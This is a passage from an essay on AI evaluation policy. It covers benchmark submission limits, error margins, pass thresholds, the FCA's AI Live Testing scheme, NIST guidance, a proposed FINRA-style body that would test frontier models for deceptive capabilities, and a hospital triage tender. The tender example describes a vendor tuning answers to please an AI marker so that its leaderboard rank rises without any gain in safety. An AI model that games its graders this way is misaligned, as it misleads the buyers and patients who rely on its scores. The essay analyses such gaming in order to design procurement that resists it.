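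A limit on submissions stops vendors from entering many versions and publishing the best. In the earlier example, the best of 27 equally good variants scored about 3.2 points too high on average. A limit of three would cut that to about 1.4 points, and publishing all three results would let buyers see how much they varied. These rules can be hard on an honest start-up whose software crashes during its first test, because its very low score would stay public. The operator could allow a rerun after a technical fault, as long as it published the failed run and the reason for it.

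Error margins discourage buyers from paying for differences that may be due to chance. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 86% has a margin of about three points either way, so a table that showed these margins would show many leading products as tied. In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST analysed data from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, using a statistical method that allows for differences between questions. It found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Ties will frustrate buyers who want a clear winner. The margins can also falsely reassure buyers, because they don't cover the risk that the questions are unlike the buyer's work.

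A tester that is independent of vendors has no product of its own to favour when it designs a test. Independent testing usually requires public money, and the tester may struggle to hire people who understand the newest models, since many of those people work for the companies that make the models.

### Making a score fit the buyer's decision

A buyer can use a pass threshold to judge whether a product is good enough for a particular use, but somebody has to choose the threshold and take responsibility for it. Respondents to the FCA asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or a firm should insist on 95%, and whether a model only had to match a human. Nassr and Mueller (2026) write in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* that firms also struggle to set thresholds for fairness.

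Luck can decide whether a tool passes when its true accuracy is close to the threshold. Suppose the pass mark is 95% on 500 questions. A tool with a true accuracy of 94% would pass about one time in five. With three attempts on fresh questions, it would pass at least once about half the time, so the regulator would need to limit submissions. The regulator could also require a score high enough to rule out a true accuracy below 95%, but then a tool with a true accuracy of 96% would fail more than three-quarters of the time. Longer tests reduce both wrong passes and wrong failures, but they cost more.

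Another disadvantage of thresholds is that they resemble licences more closely than ranks do. A hospital may see a product that came sixth as a reasonable choice, but it will probably treat one that failed an official test as forbidden. If the regulator means to forbid such products, the legislature should enact a legal requirement and a right of appeal. If not, the regulator should publish the threshold with the use it covers and the further checks a buyer needs to make.

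Testing the deployed system catches faults in the prompts, alerts and staff routines around a model. In August 2026 NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own tests of this kind. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four-stage method for assembling a series of test events, which NIST calls a "TEVV-Athlon", after test, evaluation, verification and validation. A bank can use the method to test the work it does, but its results will be hard to compare with those of a bank that chose different events. A small hospital may not have the staff to design such tests, so several similar hospitals might share one trial.

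A score should also expire when the product changes. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers continuously update large models inside their products without users seeing it, so a score may describe a version that nobody runs any more. But if every change required a full retest, a vendor might delay an urgent safety fix. A workable rule would require a short set of routine cases after a small update and a full test after a change of model. Vendors could install emergency fixes at once and retest within a month.

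Linking incident reports to scores would show, over time, whether a test predicts harm. Each report would need to include the product's version and score, and the regulator would need to know how often people used the product. According to EconoTimes, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in October 2026 that major incident reports should cover significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss might be a wrong payment that a clerk stops. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters, but simply counting them would punish firms that report honestly.

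### How the FCA tests AI in live use

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme helps firms test AI applications and doesn't rank them. The FCA selects firms with an application close to use and gives them tailored guidance from its own staff and from Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists the main questions as how to evaluate the application, govern it, monitor it in live use and manage its risks. The first seven firms, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, explored uses ranging from handling complaints to financial advice.

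Eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, joined the second round in April 2026. The uses they are testing include payments by AI agents, detection of money laundering and support for investors. The FCA (2026) expects the tests to finish by the end of the year and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. So far, there is little public evidence on whether the scheme reduces harm to customers.

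Respondents to the 2025 consultation pointed out that a model can behave very differently in use than in tests. Customers' data also drift away from the data a model learned from. A bank that watches its assistant deal with real customers can notice both problems and correct the software around the model as well as the model itself.

The FCA's testing scheme has offered only 15 places in two rounds, and Scottish Widows took one in each, so it can't replace a shared test for the thousands of firms that will never take part. The market could also treat a place as a sign of approval. Some respondents wanted "regulatory comfort" from participating, and others hoped the market would use the scheme to tell responsible uses of AI from riskier ones. A firm could then advertise "tested with the FCA" even if the test had gone badly. The FCA could prevent this by requiring any firm that mentions the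 scheme in its marketing to publish what it tested and what it found.

### Good and poor practice in the FCA's 2026 paper

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and projects such as AI Live Testing. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three main areas. The first is the treatment of vulnerable people and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The second is governance and accountability, and the third is operational resilience, or keeping services running when something fails.

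The examples cover testing results by customer group, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. Testing by group matters for the same reason as in the insurance example. If vulnerable customers ask a tenth of all questions, a bank's assistant could be 95% accurate overall and still answer them wrongly nearly a third of the time.

The FCA holds firms responsible for the AI services they buy, so a bank that relied on its supplier's leaderboard rank would still be accountable for the results. A bank that follows the examples would need its own evidence, a person in charge and a plan for when the supplier's model stops working.

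EconoTimes notes that the examples introduce no new requirements, but lawyers expect them to influence supervision. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning of a crackdown on failings the FCA detected at more than 200 companies. The examples could therefore become more influential than their legal status suggests, as a recommended benchmark might. But the FCA can already enforce the binding rules that underlie the examples, such as the Consumer Duty. A firm also can't satisfy the examples just by buying a top-ranked model.

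### What the new guidance leaves to buyers

Much of the official guidance on benchmarks is about producing a reliable score. NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that test AI, published best practices for automated tests but excluded the interpretation of results.

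A hospital could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a perfectly run test. A regulator could help by publishing, with every benchmark, one page listing the decisions its scores can and can't support. For a test of written medical questions, for example, the page might say that a low score is a reason to reject a triage tool, but that a tool with a high score still needs a trial.

The OECD's AI policy site published *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* in July 2026 as Lee Tiedrich's view, not the organisation's. Tiedrich argues that better evaluation could help policymakers decide faster, lower the cost of operating AI and make trusted products more widely available. Tiedrich also expects countries to differ on whether evaluations should be voluntary or mandatory. The distinction may matter less to a vendor if all its customers demand the voluntary test.

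### Proposals for a FINRA-style AI regulator

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful testing body on 14 July 2026. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) explains that developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States. Three days after Hassabis made the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing one based on the same template.

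In its final form, this would be a real licence, required by law, with a body that could refuse it. Quasi-certification is more likely during the voluntary phase, when banks and hospitals might ask for a pass before the law requires one. As with the classified cyber test, a pass wouldn't show that a model was good at diagnosis.

The Council's article, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, compares industry funding of evaluators with the issuer-pays model in credit ratings. It proposes separating specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation from the start. Money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing infrastructure.

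A similar split could work for sector benchmarks. A health regulator could decide how many missed emergencies are tolerable, vendors could pay into a fund for secure test computers, and a university could run the tests. This would be slower than a single body, and the three organisations might blame one another for a fault they all missed. The split also wouldn't keep results up to date. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that one-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements, so even an independent tester would need a rule for when results expire.

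### One procurement clause, written twice

Suppose a state health department wants a triage tool for 60 district hospitals. The first draft of its tender reads:

> The bidder's system must rank in the top three on the national medical leaderboard on the closing date for bids.

The second draft reads:

> In the official triage test, the system must miss no more than 3% of emergencies and send no more than 20% of routine messages for urgent review. The department will then hold an eight-week trial in four of its hospitals, using the exact version the vendor has offered and applying the same limits. After purchase, the vendor must report every change to the system and every serious error, and the department will review a random sample of cases each month. The department may suspend the system at any time. If the vendor does not correct a breach within 30 days, the department may end the contract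 and recover that year's fees.

The limit on routine messages is there because a tool that marked everything as urgent would never miss an emergency but would overwhelm the nurses.

Suppose a vendor's tool scores 84 on the leaderboard, where third place requires 86, and misses 4% of emergencies. The vendor has $300,000 to spend before the closing date, enough for one of two projects. It could try many variants and tune the answers to suit the AI marker, which would raise the score to 87 but leave the missed emergencies at 4%. Or it could study the missed emergencies and fix their causes, which would cut the misses to 1.8% but raise the score only to 84.2.

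The vendor has to choose the leaderboard project under the first draft, because improving its triage would leave it outside the top three. The second draft gives it a strong reason to improve its triage.

The trial is large enough to distinguish the two results. If the four hospitals together receive 1,500 messages a week and 5% are emergencies, the trial will cover 600 emergencies in eight weeks, and the 3% limit will allow 18 misses. If errors are independent, a tool that misses 4% of emergencies would stay within that limit about one time in eight, while a tool that misses 1.8% would exceed it less than one time in 50. Nurses keep reading every message during the trial, so no patient depends on the tool. The department would still need to monitor the tool closely after purchase, because nurses may behave differently once they rely on it.

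| Stage | Vendor's likely behaviour under "top three" | Vendor's likely behaviour under the threshold and trial |
|---|---|---|
| Before bidding | Works on whatever raises the rank | Works on missed emergencies and false alarms |
| Choosing a version to supply | May offer a cheaper version than the one it tested | Offers the version it expects to pass the trial |
| After signing | Can change the model without telling anyone | Reports changes, but may put off useful ones to avoid scrutiny |
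| After a missed heart attack | Keeps its rank and probably its contract | Has to report and fix the fault, but may argue that the error wasn't serious |

The second draft has drawbacks for the department too. Some vendors won't bid if they might have to return a year's fees, and others will raise their prices to cover the risk. A start-up may not be able to wait eight weeks for a decision. The department could pay for the trial itself. It should also choose the hospitals, since a vendor would prefer those with the simplest cases.

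The second draft still requires a score on the official test, which is one of the signs of quasi-certification. But the contract adds a duty to keep the product up to standard and a power to withdraw it. Another state might copy the 3% limit into its own tender and leave out the trial and monitoring, because those are the expensive parts. The health ministry could make that less likely by publishing the whole clause as a model contract and sharing the cost of the trials.
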